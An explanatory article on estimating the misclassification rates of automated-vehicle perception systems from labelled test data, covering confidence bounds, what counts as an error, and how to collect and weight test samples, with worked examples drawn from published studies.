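# Estimating the misclassification rate of a perception system from labelled data, and bounding it with confidence

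## What a misclassification rate is and what a confidence bound says about it

A perception system is the part of an automated vehicle or robot that turns sensor data into judgements about its surroundings, such as "pedestrian" or "clear road". Its misclassification rate is the probability that a judgement is wrong. Engineers can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it by running the system on a limited number of examples whose correct answers they know and calculating the fraction it gets wrong. A different set of examples could give a different fraction, so they also compute a confidence bound, an upper limit on the misclassification rate that allows for this variation.

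The statistical methods are much older than self-driving cars, but more now depends on them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance about a safety-critical system, so evidence from testing in operation matters more.

### A detector, 1,000 encounters and two misses

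Suppose developers test a car's camera-based pedestrian detector on 1,000 encounters. An encounter is one continuous episode in which the car meets a pedestrian it must react to. Each encounter is one trial, counted once as right or wrong. The detector reports the pedestrian in 998 encounters and misses the pedestrian in the other 2.

To call those two cases misses, someone has to know that a pedestrian was there. The correct answer for a trial is its ground truth, and it usually comes from people who review the recordings. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, fix the rule for ground truth in advance and keep it independent of the classifier's own score. The reason is easy to see: if labellers looked only at moments when the detector had reported something, its misses would never enter the count.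 (Labels can be wrong too, a difficulty that Salako and Muhammad acknowledge and leave outside their model.)

The 1,000 encounters carry no information about the opposite mistake, since every one of them contains a pedestrian. So suppose the developers also run the detector on 4,000 stretches of empty road, and on 12 of them it reports a pedestrian who does not exist. A table that sets the detector's reports against the ground truth is a confusion matrix:

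| | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a pedestrian | 998 (correct detections) | 12 (false alarms) |
| Detector reports nothing | 2 (misses) | 3,988 (correct rejections) |
| Total trials | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The miss rate in this test is 2/1,000, or 0.2%, and the false-alarm rate is 12/4,000, or 0.3%. Each rate is the number of errors divided by the number of trials on which that error was possible. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) follows the same convention for perception modules, with rates in the cells instead of counts. *How to Learn a Model Checker* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2017), which trains a neural network to predict whether a machine will reach an unsafe state, instead divides both kinds of error by all test cases. By that convention, the miss rate here would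 be 2/5,000, or 0.04%. Adding 5,000 stretches of empty road to the test would halve it to 0.02%, even though the detector had been tested on no more pedestrians. Readers therefore need to know the denominator to interpret a reported "false-negative rate".

Combining the two kinds of error into one count is even worse. The detector made 14 mistakes in 5,000 trials, but that total is consistent with anywhere from 0 to 14 misses. Salako and Muhammad study logs that record failures but not their type, and find that even deliberately cautious use of them can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

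### The rate in the sample and the rate behind it

The 0.2% is the observed miss rate. The true miss rate is the probability that the detector misses the pedestrian in an encounter drawn from a stated population, such as all daylight encounters on the city streets where the car will drive. The definition must include the population because the same detector has a different true miss rate at night.

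To get from one to the other takes a model of how the test produces its count. The usual model assumes that the trials are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independent means that the outcome of one encounter does not change the chances in any other. Identically distributed means that every encounter comes from the same population, so that each has the same probability *p* of a miss. Under these assumptions each trial is like the toss of a biased coin, and the number of misses *K* in *n* trials follows the binomial distribution:

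P(*K* = *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* trials are the misses. Suppose the true miss rate is 0.2%. A test of 1,000 encounters then yields exactly two misses only about 27% of the time. It yields none about 14% of the time, and five or more about 5% of the time. Identical detectors can therefore have observed miss rates of 0%, 0.2% and 0.5% in equally good tests.

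The developers know the number of misses and want to infer the true miss rate. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% would produce two misses or fewer in about 12% of such tests, so the result is only weak evidence against that rate. At a true rate of 1%, this would happen in about 0.3% of tests. The developers can therefore rule out 1% with some confidence, but not 0.5%, even though 0.5% is two and a half times the rate they observed.

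Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, object to earlier work that put observed detection rates into a mathematical model of the whole vehicle as though they were the true rates. An observed rate is a random quantity, so a safety proof built on it depends on which data happened to be sampled. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, had already urged researchers to change how they report classifier results by using a bound computed from the test set.

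### What the 95% refers to

A fixed procedure computes a 95% upper confidence bound from the sample. Whatever the true rate is, the procedure must give a bound at or above it in at least 95% of repeated samples. The share of samples in which it does so is its coverage. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, express the coverage at a given true rate as the sum of the binomial probabilities of all error counts whose interval would contain that rate. They call a method conservatively valid if this sum reaches the stated level for every possible true rate.

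Suppose the true miss rate is 0.4% and the 95% upper bound is computed from 1,000 test cases with the standard exact procedure (Clopper–Pearson). If the test produces no misses, the bound is about 0.30%, which is too low. If it produces one or more, the bound is above 0.4%. The probability of no misses is 0.996^1000, or about 1.8%, so the coverage at this true rate is about 98.2%. It exceeds 95% because error counts are whole numbers, so the procedure cannot achieve exactly 95% coverage.

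For the two misses in 1,000 encounters, the bound is about 0.63%. The 95% confidence level applies to the procedure before the data come in, and it does not give the probability that the true miss rate is below 0.63%. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, use the name "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" for the mistake of attaching the procedure's probability to one particular result afterwards. They illustrate it with a deliberately silly procedure that draws two numbers from a continuous distribution. If the first is larger, the procedure reports that the mean lies between minus and plus infinity, and otherwise it reports an empty interval. The reported interval contains the true mean in exactly half of all samples, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure, even though the infinite interval always contains the mean and the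 empty one never does.

The exact binomial bound is far more sensible than that, but its confidence level can still differ greatly from the probability that the true rate lies below the bound. For example, suppose a detector can only be good, with a true miss rate of 0.1%, or bad, with one of 1%. Two misses in 1,000 encounters are about 84 times as probable from a good detector as from a bad one. If the supplier makes equal numbers of both, this result raises the probability that the detector is good from 50% to about 99%. If only one in a hundred of the supplier's detectors is good, the same result raises it from 1% to about 46%. The confidence bound is 0.63% in both cases, because its calculation doesn't use the prior probability that the detector is good.

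Bayesian methods start from a prior and also produce statements of "95% confidence". Zhao and colleagues remark that Bayesian and classical confidence mean radically different things, even though people base decisions on either. In the classical sense, 95% confidence in a bound means that a system with a failure rate higher than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of doing this well in the test.

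*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found this misreading widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. The wording in technical papers can add to the confusion. For example, Phan and colleagues write that the real value lies within their interval with probability 1 − α. That describes the procedure fairly but is misleading about any interval it has already produced.

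A confidence bound is useful for some safety decisions, although Morey and colleagues conclude that researchers should prefer other theories of interval estimation. The statistician Jerzy Neyman, who set out the theory of confidence intervals in 1937, meant it as a rule of behaviour that limits how often one goes wrong. Suppose an authority accepts a detector only if its 95% upper bound falls below a required miss rate. A detector whose true rate is above the requirement can pass only if the bound falls below the true rate, which happens in at most 5% of tests. The rule therefore limits how often a given bad detector is accepted, but not the share of bad detectors among those accepted, which depends on how many bad ones suppliers submit.

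A bound on the miss rate is not enough to judge whether the car is safe. Whether 0.63% is tolerable depends on how often the car meets pedestrians and on what happens after a miss.

### One side or two

A two-sided 95% interval usually allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The lower end is mostly unnecessary for a safety claim, because a miss rate smaller than expected is no reason to reject a detector. A one-sided 95% bound allows the full 5% for the possibility that the true rate is higher than the bound, so it is lower than the upper end of the two-sided interval for the same data. That upper end equals a one-sided 97.5% bound, so a report that gives an upper figure should make clear whether its confidence level is one-sided or two-sided.

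Both ends of a confidence interval can be useful. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) builds a runtime filter that blocks unsafe actions. To infer the true situation from an output such as "clear road", the filter needs a range for the probability of that output in every situation. Too high a value can distort the inference as badly as too low a one.

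### Several bounds at once

Most assessments need bounds on both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and perhaps separate bounds on the miss rate by day and by night. If each bound has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is larger than 5%.

The union bound gives a simple way to control it, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. If each of *m* bounds has an error probability of α/*m*, they all hold at once with a total error probability of at most α. This is the Bonferroni correction. For a total of 5%, it requires 97.5% bounds when there are two and 99.5% bounds when there are ten. Scarbro and Mangal require only that the separate error probabilities add up to no more than α, so the developers could allot 4% to misses and 1% to false alarms, as long as they decide this before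 they see the results.

Cleaveland and colleagues apply the correction to a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle. They sort the detection data into bins by the state of the car, such as its distance from the obstacle, and compute an interval for the detection probability in each bin. With 20 bins, for example, each interval needs 99.75% confidence to give 95% confidence in the model of the whole car. Finer bins therefore widen the intervals, both because each bin holds fewer trials and because each interval needs a higher confidence level.

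The sum rule holds however the failures depend on one another, but it is more conservative than necessary. Scarbro and Mangal attribute part of this conservatism to the confusion matrix, where all the entries for one true state come from the same trials, so a higher count in one entry forces a lower count in another. If the bounds failed independently, one could multiply their success probabilities instead, but the gain would be small. For ten bounds and a total error probability of 5%, each bound could have an error probability of 0.51% rather than 0.50%.

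### The detector's own confidence

Many detectors attach a score to each output, for instance "pedestrian, 0.97", and engineers often call this score the confidence. It differs from statistical confidence, which comes from the test procedure and concerns the error rate over a population. The network produces the score for one image, and it can give 0.97 to images on which it is wrong half the time. Only labelled data can reveal this discrepancy.

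The score affects the error rate through the threshold. The network of Phan and colleagues classifies an input as positive when its output reaches a set value. Raising that value tends to produce more misses and fewer false alarms, so a bound from a test at one threshold does not apply to the same network at another.

Serious methods exist for judging uncertainty at a single input, but they also measure something other than the misclassification rate. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (2024) found that a bound on the risk over all inputs still left room for a significant error rate, while bounds for individual images already allowed confident decisions on some of the digits. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels, with a guarantee that the set usually contains the right one. Coppola and Mazo show that this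 guarantee had been misread in several papers on the safety of control systems as a bound on the probability of failure. The method can meet the guarantee by returning the set "safe or unsafe" often enough, since that set always contains the right label, but this doesn't limit how often the system fails.

### Where the doubt comes from

The confidence level accounts only for uncertainty from the limited number of encounters. With 1,000 encounters, the bound is about three times the observed rate, and more encounters would bring the two closer together.

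Trials that are not independent are a second source, and the binomial formula does not account for them. If the 1,000 encounters came from forty drives past the same school, many would share the same light, street and children, and the data would hold less information than 1,000 independent encounters. Salako and Muhammad concede that successive decisions by one vehicle are often linked, so the i.i.d. assumption is "only approximate, at best".

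The last source is a test population that differs from the one the system meets in use. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways this happens. A change in how the vehicle drives can alter which situations it meets while the error rate within each situation stays the same, or the error rates themselves can change, for instance when rain or a dirty lens degrades every image. Even a bound computed from a million independent daylight encounters would apply only to daylight.

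## Choosing which errors to count and the rate the system needs

The pedestrian detector in the running example had an observed miss rate of 0.2%, counting each of its 1,000 encounters as one trial. Engineers can also count frames (single images or laser scans), individual objects, driving decisions or hours on the road. Each choice gives a different rate from the same recordings, so a required rate means little unless the requirement specifies what to count.

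### One log, five rates

Suppose the 1,000 encounters came from 10,000 hours of driving, and each lasted six seconds at ten frames per second. That makes 60,000 frames with a pedestrian in the car's path. The detector misses the pedestrian in 3,000 of them, mostly for a frame or two at a time. In 998 encounters it reports the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop, and in the other 2 it never does. The recordings also show 5,000 other pedestrians, nearly all on the pavement, and the detector never reports 58 of them. Suppose also that the car makes 100 safety-critical decisions an hour, the figure Lala (2021) assumes in *Autonomous Vehicles* for difficult conditions such as city traffic or night.

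| Trial | Errors | Trials | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame with a pedestrian in the path | 3,000 | 60,000 | 5% |
| Pedestrian anywhere in the recordings | 60 | 6,000 | 1% |
| Encounter | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Safety-critical decision | 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.0002% |
| Hour of driving | 2 | 10,000 | 0.0002 per hour |

Real logs show the same pattern. In *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye ran a laser-based detector on 25,200 recorded frames, or 1.4 hours of driving. They found three safety-relevant misses that lasted 17 frames in total. That is 0.07% of frames, or 12 missed frames per hour, and about two misses per hour. Their calculation counts missed frames. They concede that, over 1,000 frames, one 500-frame miss gets the same rate as 100 five-frame misses, although the two are very different on the road.

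For a safety target, the trial should be the event that can cause harm, which is rarely a single frame. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, note that a car can make up for one missed frame by braking a little harder, but a miss that persists as the car approaches an obstacle can make a collision unavoidable. They therefore state requirements as upper limits on how often a hazardous pattern of errors occurs, such as a certain total time without detection during one approach.

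Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) work out such a pattern in *The missing link* for a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. They use physics and simulation to show that, in the worst case, interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten frames per second, leads to a crash. The car's software keeps tracking an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 in the approach.

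Salay and colleagues' detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of frames in uncrowded scenes. If frames were independent, it would miss the car in 14 or more of 55 frames in fewer than one approach in a million. But they admit that a car of unusual appearance may go undetected in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were like that, the detector would miss that many frames in at least 0.1% of approaches, more than a thousand times as often. Counting failed approaches directly is safer than calculating their number from the miss rate per frame.

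The choice of trial also determines how much evidence a log seems to contain. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, ran 240 tests of whether a limit on wrong detections still held after a change such as rain. They reached a verdict in 168 tests when they treated frames as the independent units, but in only 5 tests when they used whole recordings.

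The encounter isn't a suitable unit for every hazard. A car may follow a lorry for half an hour, with no obvious way to divide that time into episodes. Time is the better unit in such cases, but Salay and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

### When a detection counts as correct

An object detector outputs boxes, so counting its errors requires a rule for which box counts as a detection of which object. A common rule uses the intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume shared by the reported box and the true box, divided by the total volume they cover together. The IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Patel and Jung count a detection as correct if its IoU with a car marked by human annotators is at least 0.5, and they let each marked car match only one detection. Under this rule, a badly placed box can produce two errors, a false alarm for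 the box and a miss for the car next to it.

The threshold is stricter for small objects. Suppose a box has the right size but lies a distance *d* too far along an object of length *L*. Then

IoU = (*L* − *d*) / (*L* + *d*),

which is at least 0.5 as long as *d* is no more than *L*/3. The box for a 4.5-metre car can be 1.5 metres out of place, but the box for a pedestrian who measures 0.6 metres from front to back can be out by only 0.2 metres.

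Suppose that, out of 1,000 pedestrians, the detector gives 20 no box and places the boxes of another 40 a quarter of a metre too far back, for an IoU of 0.41. The same detector then has a miss rate of 6% with an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 2% with a threshold of 0.4.

Benchmarks differ in how they match detections to labelled objects, as well as in the threshold. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) notes that the public driving dataset KITTI matches by overlap and another, nuScenes, by distance. Distance between centres can hide an error in size. If a detector reports a 12-metre lorry as six metres long with its centre in the right place, the centre distance is zero, but the lorry's rear end is three metres closer to a car behind it than reported. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) measures the distance between corners instead, because the car has to keep clear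 of the whole object.

Developers must also choose a distance range. Distant objects are harder to detect, so a shorter range usually lowers the miss rate. Patel and Jung applied no limit on distance or visibility, and their detectors found 86% of the marked cars in KITTI but only 40% in nuScenes. The two sets also differ in sensor, location and trained detector, so range alone may not explain the gap. A benchmark's usual range is a poor guide to what matters for safety. The car in Salay and colleagues' example needs about 35 metres to brake comfortably from 40 km/h and stop four metres short of an obstacle, so it does not matter whether the detector finds the obstacle at 60 metres. From 80 km/h, the car needs about 127 metres to do the same, so a test limited to 60 metres would leave out the misses that matter most.

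The hardest choice is whether to count missed objects that are occluded. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* removes occluded objects before it scores a detector, to concentrate on those that affect the car's plan. This is reasonable for a parked car behind another parked car, but it also removes a child who is hidden between them and about to step out. One workable rule is to start the encounter when enough of the child is visible and count a miss if the detector then takes too long. Failing to detect the child before then isn't the detector's error, but the safety argument still has to address the danger in another way, for instance through a lower speed beside parked cars.

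Developers also need a rule for detections that the labels can't settle. KITTI marks some image regions as unlabelled and treats vans as a separate class, so a "car" reported in one of those regions or on a van may not be a mistake. Patel and Jung excluded 2,454 such detections and kept 27,175. None of their stable results changed when they repeated the analysis with the excluded detections added back. Any developer with a debatable matching rule can run the same check.

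### Why false alarms need hours or kilometres

The denominator of a miss rate is the number of objects that were really there. False alarms have no such denominator, because nobody can count the pedestrians a detector could have reported on an empty street but didn't. In the running example, the detector raised 12 false alarms on 4,000 stretches of empty road, a rate of 0.3%. If the developers had cut each stretch in half, the same 12 false alarms would have given a rate of 0.15% over 8,000 trials. A rate per kilometre doesn't depend on how the road is divided. If each original stretch was 100 metres long, the detector raised 12 false alarms in 400 kilometres, or three per 100 kilometres.

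Patel and Jung use another measure, the share of wrong detections among all those that the system accepts, averaged over frames. A planner can use it to judge how far to trust a reported car, but it depends on the traffic. A detector with one false alarm a minute has a small share of wrong detections in a traffic jam and a large one on an empty road. The system can also reduce the share by rejecting almost everything, since a frame with no accepted detections counts as free of error. In their frame-level tests, the transferred thresholds that met a limit of 1% kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A system with a limit on false alarms therefore also needs a limit on misses.

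Even an hourly false-alarm rate depends on what counts as one false alarm. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows a phantom object that stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds, which can be counted as one false alarm or as 39 wrong frames.

Brief false alarms seldom do harm. In the motorway traffic that Oboril and colleagues studied, a false alarm had to cause more than a second of hard braking to have noticeable consequences. A one-second false alarm at 130 km/h could cause a severe collision only if the car behind was less than 20 metres away. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, go further and treat false alarms as able to make the vehicle useless but never unsafe. That holds in their example, a single-lane road where the only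 hazards are stationary objects ahead, but not in traffic with other cars close behind. A target should therefore limit how many false alarms per hour last long enough to trigger hard braking.

### From a tolerable harm rate to a tolerable miss rate

A required miss rate has to come from a decision about how much harm is tolerable. Suppose a regulator accepts at most one case of serious harm to a pedestrian in ten million hours of driving, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, as a result of missed detections. The car has a critical encounter with a pedestrian, one that ends in a collision unless it reacts, once every ten hours. When the detector misses the pedestrian, the chance of serious harm is 0.5, because some pedestrians jump clear and some collisions are mild. The three quantities combine as

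harm per hour = encounters per hour × miss rate × chance of harm given a miss,

and so the largest acceptable miss rate is

10⁻⁷ / (0.1 × 0.5) = 2 × 10⁻⁶,

or one miss in 500,000 encounters. The observed rate of 0.2% is a thousand times too high. A careless reader could still pass this detector, since its rate *per decision* in the table above is also two in a million.

The result is only as good as the assumed factors:

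| Change to the assumptions | Acceptable miss rate per encounter |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tolerable harm of 10⁻⁸ per hour | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One critical encounter per hour | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One critical encounter per 100 hours | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Every miss causes harm | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One miss in 20 causes harm | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Errors in the factors multiply. If the developers know only that the encounter rate is between 0.03 and 0.3 per hour and the chance of harm is between 0.2 and 1, the acceptable miss rate could be anywhere from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, a fiftyfold range. Vaicenavicius and colleagues would take the lowest rate, because they look for conditions on a component that are sufficient for the vehicle's safety even if everything else behaves as badly as it plausibly could.

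ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction, contains a similar calculation. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) raise three objections to it, which also apply to the simple formula above. First, each probability must be conditional on everything before it in the chain. The chance of harm should therefore be the chance in encounters where the detector fails. If it fails mostly on unlit roads where cars drive fast, 0.5 may be far too low. Second, the standard's example does not sum over the different ways the same harm can occur. If misses at crossings, misses of cyclists and sudden phantom braking share the same budget of 10⁻⁷, each can have only part of it, and a tenth of the budget would cut the acceptable miss rate to 2 × 10⁻⁷.

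Finally, Putze and colleagues object to treating the factors as fixed values from field data, because how often a car meets a hazard depends on its own behaviour, such as the route it takes. An encounter rate measured with human drivers may be wrong for a car that takes motorways more often.

The tolerable harm rate isn't a statistical question, and people disagree about who should set it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. A clause in its draft let manufacturers define the acceptance criteria for their own vehicles. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected because it wanted authorities to set them.

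### Three published links between misses and crashes

Salay and colleagues start with a limit on crashes caused by misperception and divide this risk budget among hazardous situations. The crash rate for each situation is the product of how often the situation arises, how often the detector produces a hazardous pattern of errors in it, and how often that pattern ends in a crash. They then split the error rate by conditions that affect only perception, such as crowded scenes.

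For the stopped car, they conservatively set the chance of a crash to 1 and assume that the situation arises at every junction, once per 500 metres. Using 99% confidence intervals for the frame miss rates, they obtain an upper estimate of 10⁻⁴ hazardous patterns per approach. Crowded scenes contribute almost nine tenths of this estimate, even though the detector's observed miss rate was slightly lower in crowds (4.5% against 5.2%). Only 67 test frames were crowded, which raised the upper limit on the miss rate there to 11%. Labelling more crowded frames could reduce the estimate without any change to the detector.

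The case study's final figure, 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, is the probability of a crash per frame, not per hour. At 36,000 frames an hour, it comes to about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one in roughly 125 hours. Counting by junction gives the same rate, since at 40 km/h the car passes 80 junctions an hour, with a 10⁻⁴ probability of a crash at each.

Oboril and colleagues work with the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average number of hours between collisions. Their benchmark for human drivers is one severe accident per 130,000 hours of driving, as implied by official 2019 figures for German motorways. They calculate the system's collision rate by multiplying its rate of severe perception misses by the share of time in which a miss would be dangerous, such as when the car is closing in on a slower one. In drone recordings of German motorway traffic, that share was about 20%. An MTBF of a million hours,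 nearly eight times the human figure, therefore allows five severe misses per million hours.

They also ran the calculation forwards with the three misses in 1.4 hours. Counting all 17 missed frames gave an MTBF of 0.4 hours, while counting three misses would have given about 2.3 hours. Both are far below the human figure, though the test used a single academic detector on data from other roads and assumed that every undetected vehicle was stationary.

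Lala's derivation, the shortest, starts from the death rate for American drivers, who cause about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving. Dividing by 100 safety-critical decisions an hour gives an acceptable miss rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ per decision. For easy conditions such as a motorway in daylight, Lala assumes 10 decisions an hour and gets 5.5 × 10⁻⁸.

The limit is 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ fatal mistakes per hour whether the car makes 10 decisions in that time or 100, so the assumed number of decisions changes only the acceptable error rate per decision. The assumption that every miss is fatal matters more. If only one miss in a thousand were fatal, the acceptable rate at 100 decisions per hour would be 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ misses per decision. Lala also attributes all road deaths to failures of perception, and notes that the requirement becomes stricter if perception accounts for only some of them.

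Lala contrasts the target with the miss rates of 0.01% to 0.1% that are considered excellent for most machine-learning algorithms. The gap is certainly large, but its size is uncertain because a miss rate per image or per object is not the same as a miss rate per decision.

### Harmless errors and uncounted ones

One objection to all such targets is that ordinary error counts measure the wrong thing. Most of the counted errors are harmless, like the 58 overlooked pedestrians on the pavement, or a phantom car in a lane the vehicle is not using. The counts also miss some harmful errors. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, a detector can place a 12-metre lorry four metres too far away and still score a correct detection, but a car that plans to stop four metres behind the lorry would then touch it. Salay and colleagues' case study leaves out such errors because it covers only missed detections and assumes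 that the car perceives everything else about a detected vehicle correctly.

Several researchers have proposed task-aware metrics, which score an error by its effect on driving. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, combine an object's speed, orientation, distance and size with the damage a collision could do into a single safety score. Another approach runs the car's planner twice, once with the detected objects and once with the true ones, and measures how far the two planned paths diverge. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* argues that this divergence has no clear physical meaning for a single error, and instead measures the braking or evasion effort the error would require.

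These scores are useful for comparing detectors, but they are hard to use with a target such as "at most two misses in a million encounters". A weighted score is not a count of right and wrong trials, so the binomial formula doesn't apply to it. Oboril and colleagues use a rule that still gives a count. They treat an error as relevant if the real distance to the vehicle ahead is below the safe distance but the perceived distance is above it. For an undetected vehicle, they set the perceived distance to infinity. Under this rule, the misplaced lorry would count as an error if its perceived position hid a breach of the safe distance, but the pedestrians on the pavement would not.

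A task-aware metric must be tested to show that it picks out the right errors. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* checks its metric against the collision rate of a simulated vehicle, which is better evidence than a plausible formula. *EPSM* (2025), which scores the detection of objects and lanes together, acknowledges that its metric cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety. Changes elsewhere in the car, such as a new planner or a higher speed limit, also change which errors are dangerous, so developers need to keep the recordings and recount the errors after each one.

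## Collecting and labelling the test sample

The bound of 0.63% in the running example assumes that the 1,000 encounters were independent random draws from the population of interest and that every label was right. Whether these assumptions hold depends on how the developers collect and label the data. The procedure has six steps:

1. State the population, for example all encounters with pedestrians on the streets of one city over a year, by day and night, at up to 50 km/h.
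2. Draw trials at random from that population.
3. Keep every drive and every place in the sample out of the training data.
4. Freeze the detector, including its threshold and the software that processes its output.
5. Label the trials without looking at the detector's reports.
6. Run the detector and count its errors by a rule fixed in advance.

### Drawing the trials and keeping them separate

A car's operational design domain lists the conditions in which the car may drive but not how common each one is, so it doesn't define a population. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, describe the domain as an operational profile without the probabilities. The simplest way to get the probabilities right is to record ordinary driving and choose from the recordings at random.

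Developers can't sample encounters directly, because no list of them exists until someone has found them. They can instead sample one-minute stretches of driving and label every encounter that begins in each stretch. If they sampled single moments and labelled whatever encounter was under way, a 20-second encounter would be ten times as likely to enter the sample as a 2-second one. The sample would then contain too few brief encounters, such as those with pedestrians who appear suddenly.

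With one encounter every ten hours, labellers would watch about 600 one-minute stretches for each encounter they found. Teams therefore filter the recordings first, for example by keeping stretches where a laser scanner registered something moving near the car's path. The detector under test can't serve as the filter, because it would discard the encounters it missed. Any other filter can miss encounters too, so labellers should also check a random sample of the discarded stretches.

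Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the detector during training. Consecutive frames from a camera that takes ten per second are almost identical. If developers shuffle the frames and set a fifth of them aside for testing, about 96% of the test frames will have an immediate neighbour in the training data. In an extreme case, reported in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained eight small networks directly on the test examples from a dataset of artificial signals as a check, and all eight scored 100%. The same designs scored 54% to 65% on examples they had not seen.

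Separate drives down the same street can also leak information from training into the test, because they share parked cars, shop windows and perhaps a poster that looks like a pedestrian. Developers should therefore assign whole drives and whole places either to training or to testing. A shuttle that will only ever run on one route can be tested on the streets it trained on, since those streets are the population, but the test still needs new drives.

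Freezing the detector matters because a bound applies only to the version tested. Retraining the network or changing the threshold afterwards can change the miss rate.

### Samples that cannot replace a random one

A convenience sample is whatever data is at hand, such as recordings from sunny afternoons or clips that the car saved because the driver braked hard. Random sampling from such a collection doesn't correct its bias. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, tested a pedestrian detector on 1,000 frames from a public driving dataset, of which only two counted as night scenes. A random sample of 200 frames contained neither. It was a fair sample of the 1,000 frames but provided no information about the detector's miss rate at night.

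Hüger compared the random sample with 200 frames selected because they looked risky, because they showed small pedestrians, crowds or people close to vehicles. The detector missed a pedestrian in risky conditions in 98.5% of the selected frames and 34.0% of the random ones. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since only frames in a risk category could count as such a miss. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 were in no risk category, so a random sample could reach only about 37% on average.

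By contrast, the miss rate per pedestrian was lower in the selected frames (87.3%) than in the random ones (95.5%). One reason is that the selection relied partly on the detector's own output, which favoured frames where it had found at least one person. Curated hard cases can therefore make a detector look worse or better than it is, depending on what is counted. Hüger warns against reading the results as unbiased estimates and presents the method as a way to find failures with a limited budget.

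Covering many kinds of scenario doesn't yield an error rate either. Zhao and colleagues point out that testers can cover every scenario on a list and still not know the probability of a crash in a random one. The number of faults found is also a poor guide to the error rate. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so removing many of them would barely change how often the system fails.

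A detector's miss rate on simulated images can also differ from its miss rate on real ones. If a detector misses 0.1% of simulated pedestrians and 0.4% of real ones, a million simulated encounters would produce an upper bound of about 0.105%, well below the real miss rate. Zhao and colleagues find that rigorous methods for translating a simulator's fidelity into a measurable risk are still lacking. They propose a metric for how closely risk estimates from synthetic and real tests agree. To make that comparison for rare misses, developers still need enough real, labelled encounters to observe such misses. Simulation is more useful for finding failures in situations too dangerous to stage.

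### Stratified sampling

A simple random sample contains few examples of rare conditions. If one encounter in 100 involves a child, a sample of 1,000 encounters will contain about ten children, too few to estimate the detector's miss rate for children precisely.

Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the population into groups that don't overlap, called strata, and fixing how many trials to draw at random from each. Suppose the developers have recorded 50,000 encounters and draw 250 from each of four strata:

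| Stratum | Recorded | Drawn | Sampling probability | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, dry daylight | 41,000 | 250 | 0.61% | 1 | 0.4% |
| Adult, daylight rain | 5,000 | 250 | 5% | 1 | 0.4% |
| Adult, night | 3,500 | 250 | 7.1% | 4 | 1.6% |
| Child, any conditions | 500 | 250 | 50% | 2 | 0.8% |

Dividing all 8 misses by all 1,000 trials gives 0.8%, but this is the rate for a city where a quarter of all encounters involve children. To estimate the rate for the recorded driving, the developers weight each trial by the inverse of its sampling probability. An adult in dry daylight stands for 164 recorded encounters, an adult in rain for 20, an adult at night for 14 and a child for 2. The estimated number of misses among all 50,000 encounters is

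1 × 164 + 1 × 20 + 4 × 14 + 2 × 2 = 244,

or 0.49%. Without the sampling probabilities, nobody could recover this figure from the 1,000 test results. The same miss rates per stratum can also be combined in new proportions for a city with more rain.

Zhao and colleagues also allow testers to estimate risk from scenario-based tests, but only if the testers know how common each type of scenario is and how the cases within each type are distributed.

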